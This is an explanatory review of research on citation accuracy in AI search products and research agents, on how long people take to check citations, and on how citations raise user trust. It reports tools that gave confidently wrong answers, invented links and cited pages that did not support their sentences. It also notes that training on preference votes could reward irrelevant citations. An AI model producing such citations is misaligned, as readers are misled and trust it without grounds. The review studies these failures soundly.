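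The 34 annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a qualification test. One worker judged each answer, except in a sample of 250 answers that were each judged by three workers. Any two of those three agreed at least 82% of the time. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied (citation precision).

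These averages conceal large differences between the products:

| Product | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 | Sentences fully supported (%) | Citations that support their sentence (%) | Word overlap with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7 | 89.5 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1 | 63.6 | 28.6 |

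YouChat often gave no citations at all, which greatly lowers the first average. The other three products supported 65% of their sentences on average.

The type of question mattered too. The products supported 63.4% of sentences when the question had a short factual answer on Wikipedia, but only 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the products made unsupported statements on the essay questions because no web page directly answers most of them. On the ALCE benchmark, ChatGPT's citations were also much better for ASQA's factual questions than for Reddit's requests for explanations, so in this respect the benchmark findings seem to hold on the open web.

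The audit found a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and citation precision. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest rating. Liu and colleagues think this happened because some products copied or closely paraphrased web pages. A cited page nearly always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat instead copied accurate statements about biological evolution.

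This explanation is plausible, and ALCE supports part of it, since copied passages had almost perfect citation scores in its test. But the correlation rests on only four products. If usefulness and precision were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still appear about 4% of the time. The result also depends heavily on Bing Chat and YouChat. Of the two products in the middle, perplexity.ai scored slightly higher than NeevaAI on both measures.

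The evidence about copying is weaker still. Word overlap with the source correlates with precision at 0.80, but chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about a fifth of the time. The product that copied least, perplexity.ai, had the second-highest precision.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that individual answers that seem more helpful often have worse citations. A correlation across products can't establish this, because the products differed in many other ways. A better test would compare more and less helpful answers from the same product.

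Annotators gave the answers an average usefulness rating of 4.5 out of 5 before they checked any citations, so they did not yet know that about half of the sentences lacked full support.

### Audits of newer systems

Newer audits cover research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions from two existing benchmarks. They ran the models in their own research agent, so the results may differ from those of the companies' finished products.

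A program extracted each sentence and its citations from the reports, fetched the cited pages, and recorded whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Onweller and colleagues call this last measure "Fact Check" and describe it as factual accuracy, but it measures whether the page supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

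For the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. Support ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicked on a citation would therefore usually find a relevant page, but the page often wouldn't contain the facts in the sentence. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations.

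Some of these failures may come from the scoring rules. If several sentences in a passage had no citation, the program assigned them the next citation that appeared, whether or not it was meant to cover them. It also judged each sentence against one cited page at a time, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail with both. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions but do not report how often they agreed with it.

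They also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table gives the percentage of sentence-page pairs that passed Fact Check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall across the two models was 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points, over half of them between 2 and 10 calls, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell more gradually, by 22 points. Even at 150 calls, nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

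Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that models mix up facts from different pages when they have read too many. This fits Buchmann and Gurevych's finding that models cite less completely when the evidence is spread over several documents. But an agent that can make only two calls probably also writes a shorter, simpler report that stays close to a few pages. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hold the claims fixed and change only the number of pages the model reads. The tables also omit the number of citations behind each percentage, so the smaller differences may be noise. The experiment didn't measure whether the reports were true, so it doesn't show that more searching makes them less true.

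In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The tools included ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

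The tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. Paid versions were more likely than free ones to be confidently wrong. Several tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. This is good evidence that the tools were bad at identifying where a text came from, which matters to publishers who want credit and visitors. These results don't measure how often a citation in an ordinary answer supports its sentence. A syndicated copy would pass a test of support because it has the same text as the original, but an invented link would leave the reader with nothing to check.

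*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven language models on 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one claim that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

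The last two figures describe the same answers, but one is the share of statements that were supported and the other is the share of whole answers. If every statement had an independent 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were, so either the answers were very short or the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them. The second possibility would be better for readers if they could tell which answers to distrust.

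Wu and colleagues used an automatic judge called SourceCheckup. In an earlier version of their work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the judge's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, and models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. Working links were much more common in the newer audit by Onweller and colleagues, whose agent could search the web.

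In medicine, even a working link to a supporting source may not be enough. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source supports a claim and whether it suits the reader's situation. For example, a trial in children might fully support a sentence about a drug's effects but be a poor basis for an adult's decision to take it.

This evidence does not show whether citations have improved since 2023. The 74.5% citation precision of the early search products is not directly comparable with the 39% to 77% support that Onweller and colleagues found, because the 2023 audit gave credit to sources that supported a sentence only in combination, and it used human annotators and mostly simpler questions. Measuring progress would require putting the same questions to old and new products and scoring the answers by the same rules.

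### How long it takes to check a citation

Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes to rate an answer and check its citations. Few people are likely to spend that long on an ordinary search, so researchers have tried to make checking faster by pointing readers to the relevant part of a source.

The best-known result comes from Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*. Their system picks out short passages from the documents, plans which passages each sentence will draw on, and then writes the sentence, citing those passages. The researchers compared this with ALCE's method of prompting a model to cite whole documents, and timed annotators as they checked whether the cited text supported the output.

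| | Whole documents | Selected passages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: checking time | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Long answers: checking time | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Long answers: sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Checking time fell by 53% for summaries and 41% for long answers, which is the basis for the claim that precise citations cut the work by up to half. For long answers, the selected passages were about 45 times shorter than the documents, but checking time fell by less than half, so much of the remaining time probably went on reading the answer and thinking about it.

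Summaries were faster to check, but more of their sentences lacked full support from the selected passages. The missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the one next to it, so a reader who can see the surrounding text will often find them. The two methods also produced different texts, which may explain some of the difference in checking time.

There is little direct evidence that people check full-sentence citations faster than slightly shorter or longer ones. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) credits Slobodkin and colleagues with finding that sentences are the most efficient size of citation for human checkers, but the timings above only compare short passages, some of them less than a sentence, with whole documents. Full sentences still seem a reasonable choice, because Slobodkin and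 colleagues found that extending partial sentences to full ones improved the automatic support score.

Radevski and colleagues had 12 people judge whether answers were correct according to a text. Each person worked under three conditions: no highlighting, sentences highlighted by a small untrained model, and sentences highlighted by the same model after training for the task.

| Highlighting | Average time | Correct judgements |
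|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| Untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |
| Trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |

Good highlighting saved only about 14% of the time. Participants always had the full text in front of them and may have read beyond the highlights to be sure. Poor highlighting saved a little time but made people less accurate than no highlighting, presumably because some of them trusted it and missed the relevant sentence. With only 12 participants, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a citation that points to the wrong place may be worse than one that makes the reader search.

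Readers may also want to check only one detail of a sentence. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, propose letting them select any part of an answer and ask for its source. Suppose an answer about labels on genetically modified food contains the words "They deserve to know what they are eating". If a reader selects these words, the system works in two steps:

1. It rewrites the selection so that it makes sense alone, replacing "They" with "Consumers".
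2. It searches the sources for the shortest passages that support the rewritten claim.

In a collection of summaries that people had matched to their sources by hand, a reader would need 231 characters of source text on average to check a whole sentence but only 128 to check a single fact, a saving of about 45%. The paper reports a saving of 54%, but the comparison behind that figure uses the length of full source sentences for a single fact.

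The method isn't yet reliable enough to deliver this saving. When Hirsch and colleagues applied it to long answers written without citations, it reduced the source text from an average of 4,637 words to 38, not counting common words such as "the". But in a small sample they checked by hand, the selected passages supported only 59.5% of the claims, compared with 90.9% for the full documents. For summaries, support fell from 91.5% to 39.0%. The passages often left out context, for example by listing the issues at a confirmation hearing without mentioning that it was for the Supreme Court.

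Hirsch and colleagues also simulated the readers. GPT-4o split each answer into facts, and a program matched each fact to words in the answer, as if a reader had selected those words. The results therefore show how much less text a reader might have to examine, but not whether real readers would use the feature or check claims faster with it.

### Whether citations raise trust

People may trust an answer more just because it has citations. In the largest experiment on this, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some saw the answers with reference links, and others saw the same text without them. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

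Li and Aral found that links significantly raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. They replaced some of the links with broken or invented ones, and these raised trust as much as valid links did. Because the text was otherwise identical, the links must have caused the increase.

The effect was significant for three of the nine questions, those on jobs and AI, police oversight, and inflation, but not for the questions on vaccines or climate change. Higher trust may not have been a mistake, since the answers were no less accurate when the links were broken. It is worrying, though, that participants' trust didn't depend on whether the links could support the answer.

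Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

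Ding and colleagues state that the increase in trust held even when the citations were random, but their results support this only weakly. In their model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a standard error of about 0.1, so the true gain could easily be zero. Many participants may have noticed something wrong with the citations, since they could see a page's address by hovering over its number.

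These results seem to conflict with Li and Aral's, but invalid links are probably harder to notice than random ones, because an invented link can have a convincing title and address, while a page about an unrelated subject looks out of place.

On *Search Arena* (2025), a platform where people compare two systems' answers and vote for the better one, users preferred answers with more citations. In a statistical model of their votes, citations that supported a claim had almost the same weight (0.29) as irrelevant ones (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

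People who vote on scientific answers appear to judge citations more carefully. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and cared less about how many there were. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and were less likely to choose an answer whose citations didn't match its reference list. Familiarity with research may explain the difference, but the platforms also differ in their questions and how they display sources. If developers train models on votes like those in *Search Arena*, they may reward models for adding irrelevant citations.

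### How often readers check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation for just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Hovering showed only the page's address, so this figure overstates how often they checked carefully. Over half of the participants shown citations never hovered over one. Those shown five citations were more likely to do so at least once (59 of 101) than those shown one (24 of 96).

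Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found similar behaviour when they watched 12 students use nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Students hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. Most systems still averaged above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. The sample is small, and a student may read a list of sources without touching it. But Ouyang and Narechania had asked the students to evaluate each answer's accuracy, so people without that instruction might check even less.

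In Ding and colleagues' data, people who checked a citation gave the answer a lower trust rating on average. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or they may have started to doubt the answer after seeing the source. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because participants chose when to check. Those who found a random citation did not trust later answers noticeably less.

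Checking sources does seem to help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in the answers they gave with a chatbot's help. Those who verified the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot, but they still sometimes accepted answers they should have rejected.
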